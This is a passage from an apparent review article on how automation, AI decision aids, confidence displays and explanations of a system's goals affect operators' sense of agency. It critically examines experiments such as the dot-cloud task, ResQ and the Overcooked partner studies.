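The effect also depended on what participants attended to. In three of the experiments, they were told to concentrate on when the circle appeared, and the effect stayed about the same throughout a block. In the other four, they were told to concentrate on which colour followed which action, and the estimates imply that the effect grew from near zero (about 0.04) on the first trial to about 0.29 by the 36th.

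If the brain weights each cue by its reliability, the ease of choosing should affect the sense of agency most at the start of a block, when people don't yet know which colour to expect, and less as they learn the colours. Its influence did not shrink in either group of experiments. Sidarus and colleagues conclude that people use the ease of choosing as a general rule of thumb, learned in everyday life, and that optimal weighting may apply only to some cues. They suggest that a difficult choice may also make it harder to learn which effect belongs to which action, but none of the seven experiments directly tested participants' knowledge of the colours. Low ratings at the start of a block may also have left little room for a difference to appear there.

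*Priming of actions increases sense of control over unexpected outcomes* (2013) combined hidden arrows with expected and unexpected outcomes. Compatible arrows raised felt control more when the outcome was unexpected. Whether the outcome was expected made a large difference to people's ratings after an incompatible arrow, but only a small one after a compatible arrow. If this carries over to real systems, a pilot who found it easy to choose a heading might still feel in control when the aircraft responds oddly, which is when a feeling that something is wrong would be useful.

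The basic effect did not appear in *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming*, which compared a control group with people who had functional movement disorders, in which abnormal movements occur without structural damage to the nervous system. Agency ratings did not differ significantly between compatible and incompatible arrows (F(1,36) = 0.87, p = 0.36), and the two groups did not differ in this respect. A sample of that size could easily miss a difference of a third of a point, so the result doesn't refute the pooled analysis. It does suggest that fluency alone will rarely make a difference that an individual operator would notice. Larger difficulties may matter more, such as those that the computer game in *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* created without hidden cues.

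### Suggestions that people can see

Real decision aids show their suggestions openly, which can reverse the effect. Damen, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *You should read this!*, let participants press either of two buttons to produce a tone. Beforehand, the word "left" or "right" appeared on the screen, either too briefly to notice or long enough to read. Participants then rated how far they, rather than the computer, had caused the tone.

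When the word was hidden, people felt more agency if they pressed the button it named than if they pressed the other one, as in the experiments with arrows. The effect reversed when they could read the word.

A likely explanation is that people who read a suggestion and then follow it count it among the causes of what they did. People who did not notice the suggestion can judge only by how easy the choice felt. In the letter experiments, compatible letters raised ratings even though they were visible, but the task already fixed the correct response. The surrounding letters only made that response easier or harder to find, and participants would not have taken them for advice. Damen and colleagues also asked people to divide the credit between themselves and the computer, which may have encouraged those who followed its suggestion to give it some. A question about control alone might have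 produced a smaller reversal.

An operator who sees a recommended heading highlighted is in much the same position as the participants in Damen and colleagues' study who could read the word. The recommendation may make the choice faster and easier, which should raise felt control slightly, but she knows the system suggested it. The study's results suggest that this knowledge can lower felt control by more than the ease raises it.

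The number of options left to the operator also matters. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options, weaker with a medium number, and weakest with only one. They also report that people who carried out coercive orders felt less agency than people who chose freely, and that those who gave the orders felt less agency than when they acted themselves. A recommendation that the operator can easily refuse should therefore reduce her sense of control less than an instruction would, provided she considers the alternatives rather than always accepting.

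### Announcing what the system will do

An announcement changes what the operator expects without influencing what they choose. The closest laboratory equivalent is a preview of an effect, rather than a cue for an action. In *Unconscious modulation of the conscious experience of voluntary control* (2007), participants performed an action and then saw a stimulus that they could not influence. When the experimenters flashed a preview of that stimulus just before the action, participants overestimated their control over it. This happened both when participants chose the action freely and when the task determined it.

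It made no difference whether participants consciously saw the preview, unlike with the words "left" and "right". Showing people what will happen seems to increase their sense of control whether or not they notice the preview, while telling them what to do can reduce it once they notice the instruction.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation offers a reason. He proposed that people feel they caused an event when they thought about it just beforehand, the thought fits the event, and no other cause seems plausible. A preview supplies the thought just before the event. The spoken announcements in the experiment with the borrowed arms may have done the same.

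An autopilot's announcement meets only two of Wegner's three conditions. The message "Turning right" makes the pilot think of a right turn before the aircraft turns, and the thought matches what she then sees. The third condition is not met because the message also identifies the autopilot as a plausible cause. The preview experiment did not have this problem, because participants acted just before each stimulus and no machine was presented as the cause. For a supervisor who takes no action, the gain in sense of agency could be much smaller.

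Two experiments by Le Goff and colleagues bear most directly on this question. Participants supervised an aircraft while receiving messages about what the automation would do next. The researchers reasoned that this priming would restore an appropriate sense of control and so make people more willing to accept the system's behaviour. They predicted that acceptance, control and performance would increase together.

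In their summary of results, Le Goff and colleagues report that the messages improved acceptance and performance. They mention felt control in their prediction and in their conclusion that the same principles could help supervisors maintain a strong sense of control. Neither acceptance nor performance is a measure of felt control, since a supervisor who knows what is coming can prepare for it and accept it more readily whether or not she feels that she has any influence. The experiments are therefore good evidence that announcements help supervisors, but weaker evidence that they do so by strengthening the sense of agency.

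*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) studied drivers of automated vehicles in complex urban environments. When the car shared its situation awareness (its picture of what was happening around it), drivers switched the automation off less often and were no slower to take over. They may have felt more in control, or just trusted the car more once they could see that it had noticed a hazard. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring drivers' sense of agency, not only how often they intervene.

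A takeover request from a Level 3 car announces that the car will stop driving and instructs the driver to start. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) used a driving simulator with 33 participants to examine how transfers of control affected drivers' sense of agency, perceived danger, trust in the car, and agreement with its handoff decisions. It makes sense to treat agreement and agency as separate outcomes, because a driver may think the car was right to hand back control before a junction and still feel that it decided when she would drive. She may also feel fully in control a few seconds after a handoff she disagreed with, once her hands are on the wheel.

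### A prompt to press the key

Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested what happens when a computer prompts people to act. Their online experiment had 180 participants in three groups. The human-decision group pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed. The system-warning group could press the key at any time after the computer alerted them to do so. In the system-decision group, the computer triggered the tone and participants pressed nothing.

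The "warning" was a prompt for the participant's own action, not a sign of danger or an announcement of what the computer was going to do. There was only one key, so the prompt could influence when people acted but not what they chose.

The tone came 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds after the key press or the computer's action. Participants then reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice. A lower estimation error would indicate more binding:

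| Group | What set off the tone | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Participant's key press | −29 ms |
| System warning | Participant's key press after an alert | +31 ms |
| System decision | Computer | +84 ms |

The overall difference was significant (F(2,178) = 6.19, p = 0.002), as were the comparisons between the groups. Zanatto and colleagues interpret this as a stepwise loss of agency, with some agency remaining in the warning group. They conclude that even a minimal intrusion into people's decisions reduces their sense of agency.

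The 60-millisecond difference between the human-decision and warning groups is the more informative of the two steps, because people in both groups pressed the key themselves. It suggests that the alert weakened the link between the press and the tone. The error rose by 53 milliseconds between the warning and system-decision groups, but of these two, only the warning group pressed the key. Movement alone made nearly as large a difference in Kong and colleagues' experiments, so most of this step may have little to do with agency. The experiment can't establish that people who received the alert felt less in control, because nobody rated how much control they felt and all the delays were longer than the second or so at which binding works best.

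Zanatto and colleagues also varied mental workload. Before each trial, participants memorised either two or eight letters, and afterwards they said whether a particular letter had been among them. They were right 95% of the time with two letters and 77% with eight, so memorising eight letters did demand more of their memory.

Workload made a difference only in the warning group, where the average error was about 2 milliseconds under low workload and 61 under high workload (p = 0.011). The low-workload error was fairly close to that of participants who had decided alone, while the high-workload error was closer to that of participants who had only heard the computer's tone. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that remembering the letters competed with the key press for mental resources, but that doesn't explain why workload didn't affect people who pressed the key without an alert. Busy people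 may respond to an alert more automatically, though the experiment did not test this. If the pattern holds up, it is a concern for cockpits and control rooms, where operators often receive alerts when they are busiest.

The paper then recommends giving operators information about two seconds before they need to intervene, but the data don't support that figure. It is based on the finding that the warning group's errors were smaller at the longest delays between the key press and the tone. A designer would have to set the time between the alert and the key press, which the experiment did not vary. The paper also reports p-values above 0.05 for the comparisons between delays. How early an alert should come to preserve the operator's feeling of control remains unknown.

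### Answering questions instead of writing

A prompt to press a key affects only the timing of an action, but AI writing assistants can influence much more of it. One experiment isolates part of this influence fairly well. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, built ResQ, a system that helps people reply to formal emails. The language model GPT-4o finds every point in an email that needs an answer, turns each into a multiple-choice question, and drafts the reply once the user has answered.

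Suppose an employee's superiors ask him to join a committee that manages the company's fixed assets. ResQ might ask whether he is willing to take on the role, whether the annual inventory check would be a problem and whether he has any concerns. He clicks on his answers, reads the draft, edits it if he wants to, and sends it. Miura and colleagues compared this with two other ways of replying, one with no AI at all and one in which the user typed an instruction, such as that he wanted to accept the role, and the model then wrote the draft. The work divides up like this:

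| Step | No AI | Typed instruction | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the points that need a reply | User | User | System |
| Setting out possible answers | User | User | Mostly system |
| Deciding what to answer | User | User | User |
| Drafting the reply | User | System | System |
| Revising and sending it | User | User | User |

Twelve Japanese participants aged 20 to 57 used all three methods in a balanced order. With each method, they answered six test emails based on real messages that volunteers had received. After each set, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt that they had written the replies (the measure of agency) and that they had been in control of the content.

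Both ratings differed strongly between the methods. For agency, the Friedman test, which compares how each person ranks the conditions, gave χ²(2) = 22.8, p < 0.001, and for control it gave χ²(2) = 21.3, p < 0.001. The corresponding measures of agreement, on which 1 means that everyone ranked the methods identically, were 0.95 and 0.89. So although there were only twelve people, they were close to unanimous. They gave lower ratings with the questions than with either alternative:

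| Rating | Questions compared with no AI | Questions compared with a typed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Agency ("I wrote it") | Lower (p < 0.001, r = 0.88) | Lower (p < 0.001, r = 0.77) |
| Control over the content | Lower (p < 0.001, r = 0.88) | Lower (p = 0.006, r = 0.56) |

The result of the comparison with no AI is easy to explain, since a model had written the draft. The comparison with typed instructions is more informative about messages before an action, because the same kind of model drafted the reply in both cases. Before the draft, people either worked out for themselves what to say and typed it as instructions, or responded to questions and options.

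The control rating is more informative than the agency rating here, because someone who has only clicked on answers can truthfully say that they did not write the email, whatever they felt. But they still decided on the content, and they could add their own options, ignore questions, type further requests and change anything in the draft. They felt less in control than with a typed instruction, although they had nearly as much actual control.

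Fluency can't explain this, because the questions made the task easier. Participants reported a lower workload with them than with typed instructions (d = 0.81) and found it easier to understand what the sender wanted. The idea that people infer control from success can't explain it either, because participants were more satisfied with how they had completed the task (d = 0.72) and produced more text per second (d = 0.65), though that measure also rewards long drafts. Independent raters also judged the emails written with the questions better than those written without AI. One might have expected felt control to rise, given the evidence from hidden arrows and assisted steering.

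The results fit better with those of Damen and colleagues, whose participants felt less agency when they followed a suggestion they could read. ResQ's users could see that the system had picked out the issues and proposed the answers, so they had reason to give it some of the credit for both the choice and the wording. They also typed significantly less (d = 0.90), which may have caused the loss of agency. Miura and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gained a sense of accomplishment from writing prompts and revising AI output, but clicking on an option may not provide this.

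The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no participants answered the questions and then wrote the reply themselves. If people in such a condition felt as much control as those who worked without AI, the loss of control would come from not writing the reply, and a designer could keep the questions but let people do the writing. If they still felt less control, the cause would be that the system chose what they had to decide.

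## Showing how confident the system is

A recommendation alone doesn't show the operator whether the system had strong evidence for it or was close to guessing. Some decision aids therefore also display system confidence, the system's estimate of how likely its choice is to be correct. If an autopilot proposes a right turn with 95% confidence, the pilot can reasonably accept it, but at 55% she would be wise to check the traffic herself. Displaying the number doesn't change which tasks she and the system each perform, so it can affect her sense of agency only through how she interprets it.

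*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (Vantrepotte, Berberian and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory task for studying the effects of showing a system's confidence. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) uses the same task with systems that differed in how often their choices were correct. In both experiments, people performed better and liked the system more when they could see its confidence. The effect on their sense of agency is less clear, mainly because the 2023 experiment measured agency only through time estimates.

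### One trial of the dot-cloud task

Participants have to avoid a moving cloud of dots, a little like a pilot avoiding another aircraft. In the follow-up, a trial ran like this:

1. A short message announced who would decide, either "You choose" or "The system chooses", and a cross marked the start of the trial.
2. Dots moved on the screen for 800 milliseconds. Some of them formed a cloud heading left or right, and the rest were distractors with no common direction.
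3. A response screen appeared with a left and a right arrow. On half of the trials it also displayed the system's confidence in each direction, on a scale from 1 to 100.
4. On a free-choice trial, participants pressed the arrow key that they thought would avoid the cloud. On a forced-choice trial, a red square marked the system's choice and they had to press that key.
5. A neutral tone followed after 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds.
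6. Participants estimated the time between their key press and the tone.
7. They rated from 1 to 8 how confident they were that the response had avoided the cloud. After a forced choice, they also rated how far they agreed with it.
8. A green tick or a red cross showed whether the response had been correct.

The system always chose the direction in which it had more confidence. Pagliari and colleagues compare the display to a counterfactual explanation, because it also shows the system's confidence in the option it did not choose. An operator who sees 55 against 45 has some reason to challenge the choice, and one who sees 95 against 5 has much less. Pagliari and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would hold with many more options on the screen.

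Vantrepotte and colleagues call the presence of this display "explicability". The term is too strong, since the numbers don't show what the system based its choice on.

The experimenters also set the difficulty for each participant. In a calibration phase, they varied how many dots moved together and recorded how often the participant was right. They then picked an easy level, at which people were right nearly every time, and a hard level, at which they were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

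### Stronger agency with the confidence visible

The 2022 experiment varied whether choices were free or forced and whether the system's confidence was visible or hidden. It measured agency with ratings and intentional binding. When the system's confidence was visible, participants had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision, performed better and judged the system more favourably.

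Forced choices were also associated with a stronger sense of agency. This is surprising given the experiments where people felt less agency when they had fewer options or acted on orders. The task may explain the difference, because participants could barely see which way the cloud was heading on the hard trials, so an imposed choice spared them from almost guessing and was often better than their own. People whose steering the computer corrected also felt more in control when the help improved their results.

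Participants also reported how much control they had used, which Potts and Carlson distinguish from how much control they felt. When participants could see the system's confidence, they reported feeling more in control but using less control.

Unexpectedly, the sense of agency was stronger on hard trials, and participants also reported using more control. In most of the experiments with hidden arrows and distracting letters, harder choices lowered the sense of agency. Vantrepotte and colleagues took the new result as a sign that effort itself can contribute to the sense of agency. Difficulty also changed how the display and the forced choices interacted. They interpret this to mean that a person facing a hard trial alone has little to base a feeling of control on, and that a system that is accurate and correctly shows its uncertainty provides some of that basis.

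### Systems that are often wrong

If effort contributes to agency, people should feel more agency with a system they need to watch closely. Vantrepotte and colleagues tested this in the follow-up with systems at three levels of reliability. The least reliable system was on average worse at the task than the participants, the middle one was about as good, and the most reliable one was better. The displayed confidence varied with both the system's reliability and the difficulty of the trial.

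The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed the data from 34. They excluded the other six because their time estimates hardly followed the actual intervals. Each person completed 432 trials.

This time the researchers did not ask for ratings of control. They were concerned that participants might rationalise afterwards, or might call a system acceptable because they had just said they felt in control of it. Leaving out the ratings protects the measure of acceptability, but it makes binding the only measure of agency. *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018) used both measures, collecting time estimates and control ratings in a study of instructed and freely chosen key presses.

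The table gives the average estimation errors, in milliseconds. A more negative error means stronger binding. The paper reports four of these means separately, and the ones in italics follow from its overall averages:

| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability | Free choice | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence visible | −184 | *−146* | −121 | *−153* | *−147* |
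| Confidence hidden | *−134* | *−147* | *−134* | −121 | −156 |

When the system's confidence was visible, binding was strongest for the least reliable system and weakest for the most reliable one (p < 0.001 for the difference between them). When it was hidden, reliability made no significant difference. The interaction between the display and reliability was only narrowly significant (F(2,66) = 3.56, p = 0.034). The interaction between the display and whether the choice was free or forced was much clearer (p < 0.001). Forced choices produced stronger binding than free ones when the confidence was hidden, but the two did not differ significantly when it was visible.

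The paper's abstract reports "an increase in SoA associated with the most explicable system", where SoA stands for sense of agency. The results section contains no such main effect on binding. Binding averaged about −150 milliseconds with the confidence visible and −138 with it hidden, and the difference was not significant. With the display, binding was about 50 milliseconds stronger for the least reliable system, unchanged for the middle one, and about 13 milliseconds weaker for the most reliable one.

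The difference between free and forced choices also counts against using such a display to restore agency to operators who must carry out a machine's decision. With the display, binding was about 32 milliseconds stronger on free trials, where participants already had the choice, but about 9 milliseconds weaker on forced trials.

The experiment's design may partly explain the result with hidden confidence. On a free trial without the display, the system contributed nothing, so its reliability could matter only through what participants remembered from other trials. On forced trials, they did notice how reliable it was. When the trial was easy and they could see for themselves which way the cloud was going, they agreed more with the more reliable systems whether or not the confidence was visible. When it was hard, they distinguished all three systems with the display, but only the least reliable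 from the most reliable without it.

The display also made participants' own choices more accurate. On free trials, they were right 82.2% of the time with it and 78.8% without it. The gain was significant only with the most reliable system, which suggests that people used the numbers when they were informative.

### The effort account

Vantrepotte and colleagues explain the binding results by how people allocate effort. Their account has four steps:

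1. The operator sees the system's confidence.
2. She uses it to judge how much attention the decision needs.
3. If the confidence is low, she invests more effort in keeping control of the action.
4. The extra effort strengthens the link she perceives between her action and its effect, so binding increases.

Without the confidence display, the operator cannot easily adjust her effort to the system's reliability, so her time estimates do not vary with it. This explanation builds on earlier experiments in which people gave more attention to a task when the automation helping them was less reliable.

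Studies of other tasks give some support to the first three steps. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which examined breast cancer diagnosis with an AI aid, reports that low AI confidence reduced users' trust in the system and their agreement with it, and made them take longer over a diagnosis. The extra time could reflect hesitation as well as careful checking, but either way users did not simply accept a choice that the system rated as doubtful. The paper also cites an experiment in which pilots who saw continually updated confidence followed the system's recommendations less blindly. In the dot-cloud follow-up, response times also varied with reliability, but the researchers treat this cautiously because they had not asked anyone to respond quickly.

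The fourth step, from effort to agency, has less support. In *Strength of Intentional Effort Enhances the Sense of Agency*, Minohara, Wen and colleagues (2016) gave participants buttons that needed different amounts of force. Pressing harder made people more inclined to attribute an effect to themselves, but only when the match between action and effect was an unreliable guide. This fits the idea that the brain relies more on one cue when another is unreliable. However, the study measured agency explicitly and tested physical effort, which may work differently from thinking hard about a decision.

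Van den Bussche, Alves and colleagues (2020) tested mental effort directly in *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency*. Sixty people responded to the middle digit of a row that was either uniform (such as 22222) or mixed (such as 33233), and a coloured circle followed. Mixed rows slowed responses by about 55 milliseconds and raised the error rate from 4.4% to 7.4%, but binding was nearly the same for both kinds of row (p = 0.70). In a second experiment, 58 people rated how strongly they felt they had caused the circle. In blocks made up mostly of one kind of row, ratings were slightly higher after mixed rows than after uniform ones (5.64 versus 5.46 on a nine-point scale).

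Van den Bussche and colleagues expected effort to strengthen agency when people could anticipate it, as a low confidence score would let them do. Binding was somewhat stronger in blocks with mostly mixed rows, but not significantly (p = 0.089). The earlier findings they review conflict. Memorising eight letters instead of two weakened binding in one experiment, whereas physical effort strengthened it in another.

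Hard trials in the dot-cloud task should demand more effort than easy ones, and participants' accuracy on free trials fell from 94% on easy trials to 67% on hard ones. If binding followed effort, it should have been stronger on hard trials, as agency was in the 2022 experiment, but the follow-up found no main effect of difficulty on binding. With the least reliable system, the average error was −161 milliseconds on easy trials and −157 on hard ones.

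The two experiments also differ in how effort relates to agency. In 2022, visible confidence went with less control used and more agency, while difficulty went with more control and more agency. Effort can't be the whole explanation if agency rises when effort falls. The display might also add to agency in another way, for instance by making the choice feel easier, but then the account no longer predicts whether a given system should increase or decrease binding.

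Forced trials are a further problem. Pressing the key next to a red square should take less effort than working out the answer, yet binding was 35 milliseconds stronger on forced trials when the confidence was hidden. Vantrepotte and colleagues say that people without the display rely on other information, such as the level of automation, but this doesn't explain why binding should be stronger on forced trials.

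### Shorter estimates without more agency

The time estimates may have changed for reasons unrelated to agency. Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), in *How cognitive load affects duration judgments*, combined 117 experiments on mental load and perceived time. When people know in advance they will have to judge a duration, a heavier load makes it seem shorter. A common explanation is that tracking time takes attention, and a demanding task leaves less of it.

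Participants in the dot-cloud task knew that they would have to estimate a time interval on every trial. Someone who has just seen a low confidence score may still be thinking about the choice when the tone sounds. This distraction would shorten her estimate, which a researcher would record as stronger binding. The effort account also predicts shorter estimates after low confidence scores, so time estimates alone can't distinguish it from the distraction explanation, although only the effort account implies a change in the operator's sense of agency.

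Attention could also matter in other ways. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* lists attention and predictability among the factors that may underlie binding. In *Distracted to a fault*, Schwarz and Weller (2022) attribute much of the effect found with the rotating clock to shifts of attention, though the dot-cloud task used direct estimates instead of the clock.

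The distraction explanation also has weaknesses. Block and colleagues included only durations of three seconds or more, because people judge shorter ones by different processes, and the longest interval in the dot-cloud task was 1.25 seconds. Distraction should also have shortened estimates on hard trials, but it did not. In the experiment by Zanatto and colleagues, people who had to remember more letters gave longer estimates after an alert.

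This explanation might fit the forced trials better. In those trials, participants had to compare the system's choice with what they had seen, sometimes press a key they thought was wrong, and remember an opinion they would soon have to report. That could have kept them busier during the interval than making their own choice would have. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain why showing the system's confidence removed the difference.

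A simpler objection is that the interval ended with a tone that followed every key press, whether the response was right or wrong and whoever had chosen it. The system's confidence was about the direction of the cloud, and participants learned whether they had avoided the cloud only after giving their estimate. Binding in this task therefore reflects how closely people linked a key press to a meaningless sound. In Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator, where binding and ratings agreed, the interval ended with the message about whether the conflict was over, which is much closer to the result an operator cares about.

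The participants' confidence doesn't settle the matter either. They were more confident on free trials (5.87 out of 8) than on forced ones (5.41), although free trials without the display produced some of the weakest binding. Vantrepotte and colleagues reasonably reply that confidence is an estimate of being correct, while agency concerns responsibility for the outcome. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* found that agency and confidence ratings fitted different models in an experiment with a virtual hand that followed participants' movements with or without a delay. Participants seemed to take account of how noisy the signals were only when rating their confidence. Comparing confidence on free and forced trials also means little, because on forced trials the dot-cloud participants were rating the system's performance and not their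 own.

The follow-up therefore shows that visible confidence changed people's time estimates, and that the change depended on how reliable the system was. It is weak evidence that anyone felt more in control with a poor system. The 2022 experiment is better evidence that displayed confidence can raise felt control, because its participants were also asked how much control they felt.

### A more acceptable system with less binding

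Participants rated the system's acceptability after each block, and their ratings rose with reliability while binding fell. Average usefulness was 45 for the least reliable system, 55 for the middle one and 67 for the most reliable. Satisfaction rose from 39 to 74 from the least to the most reliable system.

Showing the system's confidence improved both ratings by four to five points, although the systems with and without the display were equally accurate. The improvement in satisfaction was significant only with the least reliable system. People may find an unreliable system easier to work with if it shows when its choice is doubtful.

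Vantrepotte and colleagues conclude that binding and acceptability measure different things. They suggest that binding reflects the resources people believe they should invest, and that acceptability is directly related to the control they feel. If so, participants felt most in control with the most reliable system, even though binding was weakest with that system when confidence was visible. It would then be misleading to describe the stronger binding with the least reliable system as a stronger sense of agency, as the paper does elsewhere.

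The paper also states two expectations that are hard to reconcile. The first is that a less reliable system will strengthen agency because operators have to work harder. The second, given in the discussion of acceptability, is that lower reliability will weaken agency and, with it, acceptability. Almost any pattern of binding would fit one or the other. Without a rating of control, the experiment also could not show whether feeling in control makes people accept a system.

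### Calibration and overconfidence

A confidence display is useful only if the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A system is calibrated if its choices are correct as often as its confidence implies:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{displayed confidence} = c) = \frac{c}{100}$$

If a system is calibrated, about 80% of the choices it displays with a confidence of 80 are correct. If only 60% are, the system is overconfident at that level. Reliability is how often the system is right, whatever confidence it displays. A system that is right 55% of the time and displays a confidence of 55 is therefore unreliable but calibrated. One that is right 95% of the time and displays 99 is reliable but slightly overconfident.

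Calibration is not sufficient, because the display must also distinguish good choices from bad ones. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a pilot working alone makes the right decision 70% of the time. The system is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in cloud, and the two kinds of weather are equally common. She doesn't know about the difference, and follows the system whenever its displayed confidence is above 70:

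| Displayed confidence in clear weather and in cloud | What the pilot does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and 60 (calibrated) | Follows the system in clear weather, decides for herself in cloud | 80% |
| 75 and 75 (calibrated on average) | Always follows the system | 75% |
| 95 and 85 (overconfident) | Always follows the system | 75% |

If the system shows confidence levels of 90% and 60%, the operator knows when her own judgement is needed. If it always shows 75%, she loses that advantage but still knows how often the system is right overall. If it shows 95% and 85%, she loses the advantage and also expects 90% of the decisions to be correct, when 75% are.

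Vantrepotte and colleagues designed their systems to display confidence that matched the systems' performance, so neither experiment shows how an overconfident display affects agency. But in the follow-up, reliability affected binding only when participants could see the confidence, which suggests that they were responding more to the displayed numbers than to the system's actual record. If the effort account is correct, people would put in as little effort with an unreliable system that displayed inflated confidence as with a good one, even on decisions that needed checking. And if visible confidence raises felt control, as in the 2022 experiment, an overconfident display might raise it too, without giving the operator any more actual control.

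Showing the system's confidence may also change the operator's confidence in herself. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's, and that the shift could persist after the AI was no longer involved. An overconfident system could therefore make an operator overconfident, even after she stops using it.

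In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more to an AI when they believed it was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. An overconfident display might raise both an operator's belief in the system's accuracy and her confidence in herself, so it is hard to predict whether she would delegate more decisions or fewer. More delegation seems likelier because the belief about the AI had the larger effect in that study, but no experiment described here tested the combination.

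Li and colleagues also found that people's confidence moved less towards the AI's when they were told immediately whether each decision was correct. Participants in the dot-cloud follow-up received a tick or a cross on every trial, so they would probably soon have noticed inflated confidence figures. A pilot who accepts a suggested heading may never find out whether her own choice would have been better, so she could keep trusting an overconfident display for much longer.

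## Explaining the system's goals and next steps

A confidence score shows an operator how likely the system's choice is to be right, but not the system's goal or next step. If an autopilot turns right with 95% confidence, the pilot still can't tell whether it is avoiding a storm or another aircraft, or when it will turn back. Some researchers therefore want systems to explain their goals and next steps. Such explanations have raised people's trust in an artificial partner and, in simulated driving, restored some of drivers' lost sense of control. In a large experiment on business decisions, however, detailed reasons for an AI's recommendations left people feeling slightly less autonomous.

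### Three levels of intention

Much of this work builds on a theory by the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, divides intentions into three levels. A distal intention is the overall goal, a proximal intention is the step being taken now towards it, and a motor intention is the movement that carries out the step. For a driver on her way to the airport, the levels might look like this:

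| Level | The driver's intention | What she monitors | What an automated car could display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | Catch a flight | Whether the plan still serves the goal, and at what cost | "Taking the motorway to arrive by 9:15" |
| Proximal | Overtake the lorry ahead | Whether the manoeuvre is working in this traffic | "Moving left to overtake" |
| Motor | Turn the wheel slightly and accelerate | Small corrections, mostly without awareness | The current steering angle |

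The distal intention supplies a plan, the proximal intention fits it to the situation, and the motor intention sets the details. All three remain active during the action. While overtaking, the driver still has the airport in mind and would abandon the manoeuvre if she saw her exit coming up. Not every action needs all three levels, since people often start routine actions without a proximal intention.

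Motor intentions stretch the ordinary meaning of "intention". In pointing experiments that Pacherie describes, a target jumped as people reached for it, and they corrected their movement without noticing the jump or the correction. In another version, they had to stop if the target changed colour, but when it jumped at the same time, they sometimes pointed to its new position anyway. The philosopher Chiara Brozzo objected that states so hard to access consciously are not real intentions. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, concede that this use of the term is not traditional, but reply that the higher levels keep motor intentions broadly consistent with a person's goals. If people hardly notice this level in their own movements, a supervisor probably gains little from seeing a car's steering angle.

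In Pacherie's account, a person's sense of control depends on comparisons between desired, predicted and actual states at all three levels, each with its own weight. These comparisons can give different results. The driver may overtake perfectly but miss her flight because she chose a bad route, or catch it despite driving clumsily. At the motor level she notices only that something has gone wrong, while at the two higher levels she can also tell what it is.

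A person supervising an automated car issues no motor commands, but she can still make the two higher comparisons if she knows the car's goals. Without knowing them, she can't tell whether the car is leaving the motorway to avoid a traffic jam or by mistake.

Some evidence suggests that people's sense of agency depends most on control over the goal. Limerick and colleagues cite work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over the details of a movement made no difference to people's sense of agency once they controlled the goal. Pagliari and colleagues describe a semi-automatic system that weakened the sense of agency much more when it helped people reach the goal than when it helped them follow a path. Both results concern who controls the goal, so they don't establish that a person who merely learns the machine's goal will feel more in control.

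### Reading a partner's intentions

The case for explaining goals comes mainly from research on joint action, in which people coordinate to do something together. When two people carry a sofa through a doorway, each has to predict what the other will do. Neither has access to the other's motor commands, so they base their predictions on what they see and what they think the other intends.

Pagliari and colleagues cite several findings that link this kind of prediction to agency. People felt more shared control with a partner whose actions were easier to predict. When one person decided and another followed, both felt a greater sense of agency if they shared an intention. In a study of automated driving, drivers kept a strong sense of agency if they and the car shared an intention and performed well together.

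Pagliari and colleagues argue that opaque AI systems deprive operators of the information that human partners use, and that displaying a system's intentions should supply it. They place the operator's experience on a scale that other researchers developed for human partners. At one end, people feel that "we" did something, and at the other, an unpredictable or uncooperative partner interferes with a person's own sense of agency. They expect opacity to push operators towards the second end and explanations to move them back towards shared agency.

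The argument depends on people understanding machines in terms of goals. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) provides evidence that they do. In one survey, 54 people explained what cars were doing in 14 traffic scenarios, and in another, 356 people judged the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose, the better and more trustworthy people found it. These judgements did not depend on whether people thought a person or a computer was driving.

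However, people can think of a car as having a purpose without treating it as a partner. Sahaï and colleagues found in 2019 that people could feel agency over a human partner's actions in a joint task but not over a computer's. Pagliari and colleagues note that people usually feel less agency when they share control with a robot than when they act alone. The findings on shared intentions also suggest that a display of the machine's goal may help when the operator has the same goal, but may make a difference between their goals harder to ignore.

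### Cooking with an artificial partner

*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) tested the argument with a version of the cooperative video game *Overcooked*. A participant shared a small kitchen with a computer-controlled cook that followed a fairly simple planning algorithm. They had 50 seconds to complete as many recipes as possible, which meant putting onions and tomatoes in a pot, cooking them, fetching a dish and serving the soup.

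Sixty people aged 20 to 35 took part online. Half saw only the kitchen and the orders, while the other half also saw the partner's intentions at the distal, proximal and motor levels. After three practice games, everyone played five blocks of ten games. The researchers rotated the kitchen layouts between blocks so that participants couldn't memorise them. At the end, participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with 23 statements about the partner and the teamwork.

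| Measure | Result when the partner's intentions were visible | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's perceived contribution | Higher | W = 590.5, p = 0.019 |
| Trust in the partner | Higher | W = 574.5, p = 0.028 |
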